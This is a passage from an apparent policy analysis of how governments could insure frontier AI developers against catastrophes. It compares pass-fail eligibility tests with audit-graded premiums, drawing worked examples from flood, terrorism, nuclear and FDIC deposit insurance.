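The two schemes also differ in who bears the losses when the government refuses cover. When FEMA suspends a town, uninsured losses fall mainly on its own residents, who can press their officials to fix the problem. If a state refused to cover an AI developer, the losses would fall largely on outsiders with no influence over the company, such as the shops and banks in the payment outage. The developer would, however, pay for its own poor grade, whereas in Lee County 125,000 policyholders faced higher bills because of how their local officials enforced the rules.

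## Pass-fail eligibility against premiums graded by audit

Flood insurance combines a minimum standard with discounts for exceeding it. A scheme for AI developers could copy both parts, one of them, or neither:

- cover every developer, with no safety condition;
- set a pass-fail gate and charge everyone who passes the same price;
- cover everyone, at a price that falls as the audit result improves;
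- refuse developers below a minimum and grade the price for the rest.

To compare these designs in a simplified case, suppose the state has promised to pay $20 billion if a developer causes a catastrophe, and the developer can operate at one of three safety levels.

| Safety level | Yearly chance of the catastrophe | State's expected payout a year | Developer's safety spending a year | Payout and spending together |
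|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| 1 | 0.5% | $100 million | $30 million | $130 million |
| 2 | 0.25% | $50 million | $60 million | $110 million |

Level 2 has the lowest total cost, so a good scheme would lead the developer to choose it.

### Cover without conditions: the terrorism programme

If cover is free and unconditional, the developer gains nothing by spending on safety. It stays at level 0, and the state pays an expected $200 million a year. An uninsured developer with $20 billion of its own to lose would have chosen level 2.

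The US terrorism programme comes close to this design. Before September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, many excluded it or raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover, according to Trout. Congress responded with federal reinsurance, for which insurers pay nothing in advance. Each insurer's deductible is 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines of business, and the government pays 80% of the loss above that.

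An insurer with $1 billion in those premiums would pay the first $200 million of damage and only $20 million of each further $100 million. It therefore has less reason to limit how many towers it insures in one district, or to ask their owners for better security.

Trout and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as their evidence of moral hazard. It examines the market for corporate terrorism insurance, so it bears more on how insurers behave than on how well owners guard their buildings. Claims can't settle the question because there have been none, as Representative Mike Flood, who sponsored the bill to extend the programme, said in Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026).

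Unconditional cover probably does less harm in terrorism insurance than it would in AI insurance. A landlord has little influence over which building terrorists choose, whereas a developer decides how to train, test and guard the model that causes the loss. The programme also achieved its main purpose. Trout and colleagues credit it with giving insurers the confidence to return to the market and carry more of the risk themselves.

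Congress seems content with the design. The House voted 373–15 in June 2026 to extend the programme for seven years (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The two versions then still differed on key thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). The House amendments that Legal Newsline lists concern how officials certify an attack, for example by requiring a public notice within 30 days of starting the process, and add no security condition for the buildings.

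### A gate, a graded price, or both

Now suppose the state refuses cover below level 1 and charges every developer at or above it the same $100 million premium, which is the expected loss at level 1. A developer that wants cover pays $130 million in total at level 1 and $160 million at level 2. It stops at level 1 because going further would not lower its premium.

If premiums instead equal the expected loss at each level, the developer's total cost is $200 million at level 0, $130 million at level 1 and $110 million at level 2, so it chooses level 2.

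| Design | Level the developer chooses | What the developer pays in all | State's expected payout, less premium | Payout and safety spending together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no condition | 0 | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Gate at level 1, flat $100 million | 1 | $130 million | $0 | $130 million |
| Graded price | 2 | $110 million | $0 | $110 million |
| Gate at level 1, graded price above it | 2 | $110 million | $0 | $110 million |

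A gate can do just as well as a graded price if officials set it at the right level. With a gate at level 2 and a flat price of $50 million, the developer would also choose level 2 and pay $110 million in total. But the right level may differ between developers. Suppose another firm would have to spend an extra $70 million, not $30 million, to get from level 1 to level 2. That would prevent only $50 million of expected losses, wasting $20 million a year. A gate at level 2 would force the firm to spend the money anyway, while a graded price would let it stay at level 1.

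Adding a gate to a graded price makes no difference to the developer in the table, but it matters for one that would lose $150 million a year in sales by delaying its products to reach level 1. Under a graded price alone, that developer would stay at level 0 and pay the $200 million premium, because level 1 would cost it $280 million. On average the premiums would pay for the state's losses, but the public would face twice the chance of a catastrophe. A gate would deny the developer cover, but this would stop it from operating only if it needed cover to do so.

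### Evidence that graded prices change behaviour

Nuclear plants have been charged for coverage both by a simple formula and through premiums that depend on inspections. For the government's indemnity, each plant historically paid a fixed rate per unit of its maximum power output. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* points out that such a fee could not have encouraged any precaution except building a smaller plant. American Nuclear Insurers, by contrast, uses inspections to set an "engineering rating factor" for each site, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout cites data showing that this factor correlates with the nuclear regulator's reports and with the industry inspectors' safety index. This suggests that the insurer's inspections detect real differences between plants, but it isn't evidence that the surcharge made plants safer.

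The best test of the effect of price itself comes from petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak into drinking water. Some US states ran public funds that covered clean-up at a price that hardly depended on the tank. In a 2011 study that Trout cites, Yin, Kunreuther and White used records from before and after one state closed its fund and owners had to buy private insurance. They estimated that leaks fell by more than 20%, because insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks and owners replaced them sooner. However, an insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form, and leaks are common enough to count.

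In motor insurance, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, according to a study by Jin and Vasserman that Trout also cites. These drivers were already safer than average, so the result may not apply to reckless ones.

Neither case involves catastrophes, and in both the insurer could measure the thing it was pricing.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

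Auditors of AI developers will sometimes get the safety level wrong, particularly when they judge rare dangers. Suppose the auditor identifies the true level with probability *q* and otherwise reports level 1, a safe answer for an auditor who is unsure. The calculation also assumes the following:

- The developer cares only about its average yearly cost.
- Premiums equal the true expected losses.
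- Cover is worth the same amount, *V*, to the developer at every safety level.
- The auditor never fails a developer that is really at level 1.
- A developer that fails pays no premium or fine, and cannot try again that year.

Under graded premiums, a developer at level 2 pays $50 million if the auditor is right and $100 million otherwise. Its average premium is 100 − 50*q* (in millions of dollars), where *q* is the probability that the auditor is right. Adding its $60 million of safety spending brings the total to 160 − 50*q*. A developer at level 1 always has a total cost of $130 million, because the auditor always reports it as level 1. Level 2 is therefore cheaper only if *q* is greater than 0.6.

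A very poor audit makes things worse. A developer at level 0 would pay $200 million when caught and $100 million otherwise, an average of 100 + 100*q* million dollars. If *q* is below 0.3, this average is less than $130 million, so the developer would spend nothing on safety.

Under the gate with a flat price, a developer at level 1 gains *V* − 130. At level 0 it slips through with probability 1 − *q*, gaining (1 − *q*)(*V* − 100) on average. It prefers level 1 if

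*V* − 130 > (1 − *q*)(*V* − 100), which simplifies to *V* > 100 + 30/*q*.

| Chance that the auditor is right (*q*) | Level chosen under a graded price alone | Value of cover above which the gate leads to level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | $133 million |
| 0.7 | 2 | $143 million |
| 0.5 | 1 | $160 million |
| 0.2 | 0 | $250 million |

The main argument for a pass-fail gate is that it can get a developer to level 2 even when the audit is too unreliable for a graded premium to do so. It works only if the developer badly wants the cover.

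Some of the assumptions make the gate look more effective than it would be in practice. Cover is worth more to a careless developer, which is more likely to need it, so such a developer has a stronger incentive to try to pass the audit without taking more care. Auditors may also wrongly fail good developers. If they fail a level 1 developer with probability *f*, the condition becomes *V* > 100 + 30/(*q* − *f*). With *q* at 0.6, a 10% rate of wrongful failure raises the value *V* must exceed from $150 million to $160 million.

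The state could compensate for a poor audit by widening the differences between the premiums for each level. If the premiums for levels 1 and 2 differed by $150 million, level 2 would be worthwhile whenever *q* exceeded 0.2. Private investors might charge widely different premiums anyway. In the catastrophe bonds that Reti and Weil propose, each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge set by an independent "Catastrophic Risk Index" of its safety practices. They assume an expected loss of 2% of the cover a year and a total price of 10% to 14%, which is five to seven times the expected loss. If the surcharge grew in proportion, the price differences between grades would also be five to seven times the differences in expected loss.

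If premiums differ steeply between audit levels, an auditor's mistake can leave a developer with a large and arbitrary bill. A level 2 developer wrongly rated level 1 would pay $150 million too much and would probably go to court. A level 1 developer could save $150 million, many times the audit fee, if a lenient auditor rated it level 2.

### How deposit insurance uses secret grades

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects depositors when American banks fail, uses both pass-fail eligibility and graded premiums. It admits banks that meet its standards and can end a bank's insurance for unsafe practices. In 1991, Congress told it to charge riskier banks more, and it began doing so in 1993.

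The FDIC sets each bank's yearly deposit insurance rate by combining examiners' grades with financial ratios, such as the bank's capital relative to its assets. Examiners grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market prices, and give it an overall grade. The grades are secret, and banks may not publish them.

| Overall grade of an established bank with under $10 billion in assets | Yearly rate per $100, before adjustments, from January 2023 |
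|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 to 18 cents |
| 3 | 8 to 32 cents |
| 4 or 5 | 18 to 32 cents |

The rate applies roughly to the bank's assets minus its equity. On a base of $8 billion, the lowest rate costs $4 million a year and the highest $25.6 million. The examiner's judgement sets a range for the price, and the bank's accounts determine where the price falls within it. The ranges overlap. Similarly, in an AI scheme, the auditor's overall opinion could set the range, and figures such as the share of agent activity a developer monitors could determine the price within it.

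The evidence on the grades is mixed. Cole and Gunther (1998) found that once a bank's grade was more than two quarters old, a statistical model using public accounts usually predicted the bank's survival better than the grade did. AI developers publish no comparable accounts that could stand in for an out-of-date audit.

Grades also depend on the examiner. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that the federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as the state ones. Since both looked at the same banks, the difference came largely from the examiners. In the example's terms, *q* was well below 1 even in bank examination, where examiners have long experience and detailed accounts to work from.

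Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after a run by its depositors, partly because rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished. The FDIC first estimated the cost at $20 billion. The downgrade was too late to affect the bank's insurance premium, and this is the kind of loss that an AI reinsurance scheme would exist to cover, though one failure can't show that the grades are useless.

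The FDIC's premiums have also rewarded safety less in practice than on paper. A 1996 law largely stopped it from charging well-capitalised, highly graded banks while its fund was healthy. For about a decade, more than nine in ten banks paid nothing, so a bank in the best group could not lower its premium by becoming safer. An AI scheme would face the same pressure to waive premiums, because a catastrophe fund would look too large in every year without a catastrophe.

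Regulators keep bank grades secret partly because a bad one could start a run. AI developers don't face runs of that kind. Customers could use a published grade to choose a safer supplier, and outsiders could use it to check whether the grader was consistent. But a detailed report on weak security would help thieves, so the scheme could publish the overall grade at once and the details after the developer had fixed the problem.

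### Fees set by a survey of experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes to set the price without an audit, by asking experts how dangerous each kind of model is and paying them to answer honestly. The government would insure developers directly, with no insurers in between, and cover would be compulsory. The scheme has six steps:

1. A government agency sets a threshold of "effective compute", meaning the computing operations used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficient the methods have become.
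2. The agency estimates the harm that various disasters would cause.
3. Every year or so, it asks a panel how likely each disaster is within a given time, for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Most panellists are independent experts, but developers take part too.
4. Each panellist also predicts how the others will answer. The panel's pay depends on a formula called the Bayesian Truth Serum.
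5. The agency turns the answers into a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey. Developers pay a fee for each training run, and only those that took part in the last survey may train a frontier model.
6. The government uses the money for public purposes, including a fund for safety research.

The formula in step 4, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than the panel predicted. If a share *x* of the panel gives an answer, and the geometric mean of the panel's predictions for that share is *y*, everyone who gave that answer scores ln(*x*/*y*). The formula also rewards panellists for predicting the shares accurately.

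Suppose a panel is asked whether a disaster has more than a 1% chance, and it predicts that 25% will answer yes. If 40% do, those who answered yes score ln(40/25), or 0.47, and those who answered no score ln(60/75), or −0.22. This scoring encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who believes the risk is above 1% will expect that view to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts, and so will expect the honest answer to score higher.

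Developers could reveal how dangerous they think their models are without revealing the secrets that opinion is based on. This would be an advantage over an audit, which requires outsiders to see those secrets.

The research fund would use quadratic financing, a matching rule under which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the project gets $4 million and the state adds nothing. If four developers each give $1 million, it gets $16 million, of which the state pays $12 million. The rule favours research that helps several developers, which each would otherwise leave the others to fund.

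The scheme's most obvious weakness is that developers want low fees. Trout suggests paying enough for honesty to outweigh the fee, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. With the second option, a developer would gain by raising its rivals' fees, which discourages collective understatement but could encourage exaggeration. He would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and fill most of the panel with people who have no stake.

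The formula also fails if panellists already know what the others think, because each person is supposed to predict from their own knowledge. Trout would therefore bar participants from polling experts just before the survey, but anyone else can publish a poll of AI researchers, and the paper cites a large one. He also concedes that the method needs more testing.

An honest panel can still be wrong. The formula pays for sincere answers whether or not they are accurate, and disasters are so rare that the panel would have almost no outcomes to check its answers against.

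The biggest difficulty in choosing between pass-fail eligibility and graded premiums is what the fee depends on. The paper recommends basing it on effective compute. Two developers that use the same compute would then pay the same fee even if one is at level 0 and the other at level 2, so the fee gives neither a reason to become safer. Trout finds a similar fault in the old nuclear fee. He says the survey questions would show developers which risks to reduce, and the agency could ask about models with particular safeguards. The survey could replace an estimate of how much a safeguard matters, but an audit would still have to confirm which safeguards each developer has.

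### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can reduce harm, in Trout's view, where customers previously had too little reason to take care. His 2025 paper argues that insurers work hardest at this when they have:

- a few large customers, because inspecting thousands of small ones costs too much;
- large sums at stake, with industry insiders telling him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention;
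- risks too rare to learn about from claims, so that they must study the causes;
- few competitors, since rivals can otherwise benefit from their safety research for free;
- clear and strict liability, because otherwise they may find it cheaper to help customers avoid lawsuits than to prevent harm.

Frontier AI already meets the first of these conditions. Legislation could create most of the others, but Trout warns that a badly drafted law would achieve little.

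| | Mandate he expects to fail | Mandate he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Losses covered | A wide range, many of them small | Named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure, that insurers cannot exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including the developer's own captive | Highly rated insurers, with no captives |
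| Likely result | Insurers sell cheaply and wait for claims to teach them the risk | One specialised insurer that must study the risk in advance |

He doubts that the ordinary market would offer the cover in the right-hand column. From conversations with insurers, he expects a few to sell limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, for annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, and supply to fail much above $500 million. He therefore thinks the government should encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members. If developers cannot agree, he would have the government threaten to make insurers set up a joint underwriting association, in which many companies share one difficult risk. American Nuclear Insurers began as an association of this kind.

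The framework is persuasive on the choice of insurer, but its support comes largely from selected cases in other industries, and Trout says it needs more empirical testing. Under negligence law, a single insurer covering the whole industry would have little reason to improve the industry's usual practice, because courts often judge a company by that practice. This is one reason he prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was not careless.

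As in the earlier example of the deeper audit, the mutual would also have much less at stake than the state. If the mutual covers $2 billion and the state covers the next $20 billion, moving a developer from level 1 to level 2 costs $30 million a year but saves the mutual only $5 million on average. The state would therefore still need a graded price or a condition of its own.

### Whether tests should accompany prices or replace them

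Pass-fail tests could replace graded premiums entirely, because nobody can state the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, but officials can at least check whether a developer monitors its agents or guards its model weights. Trout himself makes part of this argument, noting that insurers who cannot price an individual company's technology often make particular precautions a condition of cover, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication.

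He thinks a crude price is still useful. Insurers can charge by the size of a company's operations, which discourages developers from deploying risky systems too widely, even if it doesn't make them more careful. But he considers flat-fee compensation funds the worst form of insurance for moral hazard. His example is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which is funded mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. He thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. By that reasoning, an AI scheme that charges everyone the same price needs a demanding eligibility test.

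Premiums graded by audit could replace pass-fail eligibility tests. Developers know their own costs and can find cheaper ways to become safer than officials would, and graded premiums reward every improvement, not only the one that reaches the pass mark. If the premiums are set correctly, a pass-fail test mainly adds paperwork and disputes.

Graded premiums are hard to price correctly. If officials estimated the chance of a catastrophe at a third of its true value at every level, the premiums would be $67 million, $33 million and $17 million at levels 0, 1 and 2, and the developer would stop at level 1. If they estimated it at a quarter, the developer would stay at level 0. Underestimates of that size are plausible, since a government report on nuclear accidents once put their frequency 50 times lower than insurers did. If officials overestimated the chance threefold, the developer would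 still move to level 2 but would pay far more than it should.

Premiums also leave out any harm that the state has not promised to cover. If the catastrophe caused another $40 billion of uninsured damage, moving from level 1 to level 2 would prevent an average of $150 million of harm a year but cut the premium by only $50 million. A developer that had to spend $80 million on the move would not make it, although the public would gain. Requiring level 2 for eligibility would solve this problem, and so would a premium that counted the uninsured harm, but someone would have to estimate that harm.

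The stronger case is for using both pass-fail conditions and graded premiums, each where the evidence supports it. An auditor can usually count unread alarms, monitored activity and people with access to the weights accurately enough for a graded price to work. Auditors can judge the adequacy of a developer's whole framework much less reliably, with *q* perhaps below 0.6, so a small difference in price would not get a developer to improve it. The scheme would do better to treat a few serious failings in the framework as grounds for refusal and leave finer distinctions out of the premium.

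A drawback of this combination is that, as in the earlier staffing example, developers would put their effort into whatever the audit measured. Changing the measures used to set premiums from year to year would reduce the problem, but also make premiums harder to predict.

### If buying cover is voluntary

All the comparisons so far assume that the developer wants cover, but one with only $10 billion to lose would stay outside the scheme under either design. Without cover, its expected loss plus safety spending is $100 million at level 0, $80 million at level 1 and $85 million at level 2, so it operates at level 1. Joining the scheme would cost it at least $110 million under the graded price, and $130 million under the gate with a flat price.

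The state could attract the developer with a rebate of a little over $30 million a year on every grade, which would cut premiums to about $170 million, $70 million and $20 million. The differences between grades would not change, so the developer would still choose level 2, at a total cost of just under $80 million. The extra $30 million of safety spending would prevent $50 million of harm a year. But the state would receive only $20 million for a promise that costs it $50 million on average, and if it gave five developers the same rebate, it would pay out $150 million a year.

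A flat discount on the premium for one grade would be a mistake because it would narrow some of the premium differences that give developers a reason to improve.

Overconfident developers are harder to attract. Trout argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks, since caution slows their rivals. Suppose a developer has $20 billion to lose but thinks the chance of a catastrophe is a tenth of the true figure. It believes staying uninsured at level 0 costs only $20 million a year, so a fair premium seems far too high and it refuses cover. If the law requires it to buy cover at the graded price, its own opinion of the risk no longer matters. It pays $200 million, $100 million or $50 million depending on the audit, and level 2 is the cheapest choice.

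Demand can also come from people other than the insured. Most building owners can decline terrorism cover, but many buy it because their lenders insist. BOMA International (2026), which represents owners and managers of commercial buildings, says that a two-week lapse in the programme around the start of 2015 put borrowers in technical default on their loans and slowed new financing. BOMA was lobbying for the programme's renewal and gives no count of the defaults. Still, if lenders or large customers required AI developers to carry cover, *V* could easily pass the $133 million to $160 million that a gate needs with a moderately good audit.

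Making cover compulsory stops developers from staying out, but it turns a pass-fail test into a licence, as it could in Stetler's scheme, and officials may hesitate to fail anyone. With graded premiums, even the worst developer can carry on if it pays. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could make a minimum amount of catastrophe-bond cover a condition of a licence. A developer would then need investors willing to provide that cover at a price it could afford, and an unusually dangerous developer might find no buyers for its bonds.

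## Whether a government can refuse or withdraw cover

A government that refuses to cover a dangerous AI developer may end up paying for an accident anyway, because the damage will have hit its own voters, banks and businesses. An investor who turns down the same developer's bonds loses nothing when the accident happens. The government therefore has a commitment problem. Before a disaster, it gains by threatening to leave unsafe firms unprotected, but afterwards it has little reason to carry out the threat.

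### How an expected rescue weakens the test

A firm that expects a government bailout has less to lose from an accident, an effect Trout calls charity hazard. It resembles the judgment-proof problem but can be worse, because a judgment-proof firm still risks everything it owns, while a firm that counts on a rescue may expect to lose less.

The table uses the three safety levels from the previous section to show how much this matters. Suppose a developer with $20 billion to lose stays outside the scheme. The table gives its average yearly cost, including safety spending, for different beliefs about the chance of a rescue that would spare it the whole loss.

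| Expected chance of rescue | Cost at level 0 | Cost at level 1 | Cost at level 2 | Level it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $130 million | $110 million | 2 |
| 50% | $100 million | $80 million | $85 million | 1 |
| 90% | $20 million | $40 million | $65 million | 0 |

Joining the scheme at the graded price would cost the developer at least $110 million. If the developer expects no rescue, staying out would cost it the same. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a rescue, it would save $30 million a year by staying out and spending less on safety.

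The government can compensate victims without weakening these incentives if it then recovers what it can from the developer. Sparing the developer does weaken them, though there may be good reasons to do so. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the others should pay the rest. He thinks the cleanest protection against moral hazard is to make the responsible firm exhaust its own money first. But he worries that its collapse could interrupt important safety work, or that its staff and technology could end up with less scrupulous owners or foreign competitors.

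One of his solutions is to allow exceptions to the rule, but every large developer could expect to be an exception. His other suggestions would make a rescue less attractive by treating the money as a loan and restricting the firm's access to government grants and legal safe harbours. If the developer in the last row had to repay half of any rescue, it would choose level 1 instead of level 0.

Congress could also forbid officials from rescuing an excluded developer. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but a rescue that needs a new law is slower and less certain. Congress would still face great pressure to allow one. Trout and colleagues note that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the September 2001 attacks froze construction and grounded aviation. They warn that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if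 it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. A government facing that prospect would probably care more about keeping businesses open than about whether the developer had passed an audit.

### Three suppliers for most deployments

Refusing cover is also hard before any accident, because so many businesses depend on so few developers. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, which would mean that at least one of them supplies more than a quarter. The 80% figure doesn't measure how important each deployment is, and it could change quickly, since they also report that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025.

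Suppose 100,000 businesses use AI and 27,000 of them rely on one developer's model. If the state excludes that developer from its reinsurance, those businesses can recover only what the developer and its private insurers can pay. If the state also reinsures the businesses' own policies and applies the exclusion there too, their insurers have reason to stop covering losses caused by the model. The businesses did nothing wrong, and most had no way to judge the developer's safety.

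The excluded developer's customers could switch to another model, but they would have to test their systems again. If they all moved to the other two large providers, each provider would supply about 40% of deployments, and a defect in either provider's model would cause more simultaneous claims than before.

A government's threat to refuse or withdraw cover is least believable against the largest developers, whose accidents would probably cost the most. Officials could exclude a developer with 1% of the market without much disruption. An eligibility test might therefore constrain only small firms, and even protect the large ones from competition.

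Banking offers a partial answer, because regulators can let a bank fail more easily when its customers can carry on at another one. Between 1934 and 1967, the FDIC paid out to protect depositors at 470 troubled banks. In 190 of those cases, which involved 69% of the accounts, another insured bank took over the deposits, according to the FDIC's annual report for 1967. An AI scheme could require large developers to maintain a plan for moving customers to a rival's model, and encourage critical businesses to keep a tested second model ready. This would be expensive, but it would probably do more to make exclusion believable than a strongly worded law.

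### How often the FDIC has ended a bank's insurance

The FDIC can end a bank's insurance if the bank engages in unsafe practices, is in an unsafe condition or has broken the law, under the U.S. Code. The procedure has several steps:

1. The FDIC notifies the bank's main regulator, so that the regulator can get the problems fixed. The FDIC's enforcement manual reserves this step for cases where other measures have failed.
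2. If the problems remain, the FDIC's board issues a notice that it intends to end the insurance, with its findings and an order setting a hearing.
3. The bank can defend itself at the hearing before the FDIC decides.
4. If the insurance ends, the bank must tell its depositors. Their existing deposits, less any withdrawals, stay insured for between six months and two years, according to the statute as the Federal Reserve reproduces it.

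The FDIC began proceedings to withdraw insurance from 195 banks between 1936 and 1967. Most fixed their problems, closed or merged into another bank. At least one kept operating after losing its insurance but suspended business four months later.

In 1966 Congress gave the FDIC the power to order a bank to stop a particular practice, a milder step than terminating its insurance. The FDIC's annual report for 1981 counts 264 of these cease-and-desist orders since January 1971, against 53 "termination of insurance orders". The 53 probably overstate how many banks lost their insurance, because the three from 1981 were notices of intention that told the banks what to correct. According to the report, the threat led many banks to fix their problems before any final action.

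More recently, the FDIC seems hardly to have used the power. Its published figures show no involuntary terminations in 2005–2007 (*2007 Annual Report*), 2010–2012 (FDIC figures for those years), 2013 (the FDIC's 2015 figures), 2014–2016 (*Annual Report* for 2016) or 2021–2025 (*Annual Report 2023* and *Annual Report 2025*). Over these 15 years the agency took more than 4,300 formal actions against banks and individuals. In 2010 alone it issued 372 consent orders, in which a bank agrees to make changes.

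Insurance does end for other reasons. All 42 terminations in 2023–2025 were voluntary, and in 39 of them the bank had no deposits left. The FDIC (2026) announced six termination orders for March without saying whether they were voluntary, but they probably were.

The FDIC rarely refuses banks when they apply for deposit insurance either. It approved all 25 applications it decided in 2023–2025. Weak applicants may have withdrawn before a decision, so this does not mean the entry test is easy.

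An unused power can still work, as the 1981 report suggests. But the FDIC's inspector general found that during the 2008–2011 crisis, examiners often spotted poor risk management but waited to act until a bank's capital fell, which was often too late. Similarly, Republic First Bank had large unrealised losses on its bonds. The FDIC knew of the risk, but the losses did not count in the bank's capital ratios. When the bank had to recognise them, every ratio fell below zero and the bank closed.

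The inspector general recommended that regulators consider triggers for early action that don't depend on capital, and the FDIC proposed rules on this in 2026. An AI scheme would need such triggers even more, since a developer has no capital ratio that falls as its models become more dangerous.

### Responses short of exclusion

Officials are more likely to impose a penalty if it does not hurt the developer's customers. Suppose exclusion would cost a developer $500 million, but the developer thinks officials would exclude it only 2% of the time. Its expected cost is $10 million. An $18 million surcharge that officials impose 90% of the time has a higher expected cost, $16.2 million.

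| Response | What it does to the developer | What it does to customers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge | Raises its costs at once | Little, unless it raises prices | Officials may set it too low |
| Higher retention | Makes it pay more of any accident | Less certain payment if it is short of money | Has little effect on a firm that cannot pay |
| Probation | Adds inspections and a deadline | Little | Officials can keep extending the deadline |
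| Cover for existing models only | Makes new models harder to sell | Keeps current users covered | Leaves the state exposed to faults in existing models |
| Bar on new training runs | Lets rivals get ahead | Little at first | Needs a law, and inspectors who can detect hidden runs |

The earlier example of the $20 million safety measure shows why a surcharge may work better than a higher retention. Under the tower of cover, the measure saves the developer only $2.65 million a year. The state could persuade the developer to adopt it with a surcharge of just over $17.35 million a year that ends on adoption. To get the same result through a higher retention, the state would have to add about $17.35 billion to the developer's share of the loss, more than many developers could pay.

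Surcharges can also be too small to matter, as with FEMA's $50 probation charge in flood insurance. Federal crop insurance has a stronger penalty. Under the Agricultural Act of 2014, farmers who drain wetlands or farm highly erodible land without a conservation plan can lose their premium subsidy, which on average covers more than half the premium. They can still buy the policy, so the government can penalize them without leaving them uninsured.

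Covering only existing models would resemble how old deposits are treated when a bank loses its insurance. Businesses would have time to switch, and the developer could not win new customers by promising them public cover. Two years would be too long for AI, but six months might be enough if customers already had a second model ready. This approach suits a developer whose newest model failed a test, but it makes much less sense if the auditor found that thieves could easily steal the weights of models already on sale.

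A ban on new training runs puts most of the cost on the developer and stops the risk from growing, but it would leave existing dangers in place. A regulator would have to enforce the ban, because a reinsurer can only withhold money.

### Making cover a condition of operating

If cover is compulsory, the eligibility test works as a licence, and a developer that failed it would have to stop operating. The government would then never have to decide whether to rescue an excluded developer after an accident.

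But this only makes the difficult decision come earlier. Officials would have to shut down, when nothing has gone wrong, a company that supplies perhaps a quarter of deployments. Regulators who have gone years without ending a bank's insurance against its will may not do it. An auditor might also hesitate to report a failure that would close the company.

A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. The law could stop only the activity that failed safety requirements, such as a training run without adequate containment or the release of an untested model, and let existing products continue under a surcharge. Officials would then need to shut down the whole company only if its existing products were too dangerous to keep running.

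### Notice, appeal and the final decision

A developer that already has cover needs more protection than one applying for the first time, because its customers and lenders have relied on it. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told courts to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's interest. The Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, since recipients could have one later. An AI scheme could probably also restrict cover quickly in an emergency, if a prompt hearing followed.

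The notice should identify the condition the developer failed to meet, the evidence of the failure and what would correct it. The developer should be able to ask for a second auditor to repeat the disputed tests, and then appeal to a panel that includes technical experts. A court could review the panel's decision.

Developers can use appeals to delay adopting the safety measure. A developer that saves $17.35 million a year by not adopting it would save almost $35 million during a two-year appeal. The scheme should therefore collect the surcharge from the date of the notice and refund it with interest if the developer wins.

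The evidence at the hearing may include trade secrets, descriptions of security weaknesses or unreleased models, and results from classified government tests. The panel should see all of it. The developer's lawyers and experts with security clearance could examine classified evidence in a closed session. The public should still learn the outcome and the general reason for it. Bank examiners' grades are similarly secret, but the FDIC publishes its enforcement orders every month.

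The auditor should establish the facts but not decide on cover, because an auditor that could close a company would face enormous pressure to pass it. A failed condition could trigger a surcharge automatically. A board whose members serve fixed terms could decide on exclusion, and it should be separate from departments that promote or buy AI. Its staff should also rotate regularly. In 2024 the government's audit office criticised the FDIC for not requiring its case managers for large banks to rotate, which it said helps keep supervisors independent. The FDIC says it has acted on the findings where appropriate. AI officials could become even closer to the companies they supervise, because there are only five or so developers.

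After a catastrophe, the state might also be tempted to refuse cover it had promised. In the worked example it would owe $26.5 billion, which gives it a strong reason to look for some minor condition that the developer had breached. If developers expect this, both cover and passing the test are worth less to them. This is another reason to let a certificate in force on the day of the security failure settle eligibility, unless the developer obtained it by deliberate deception.
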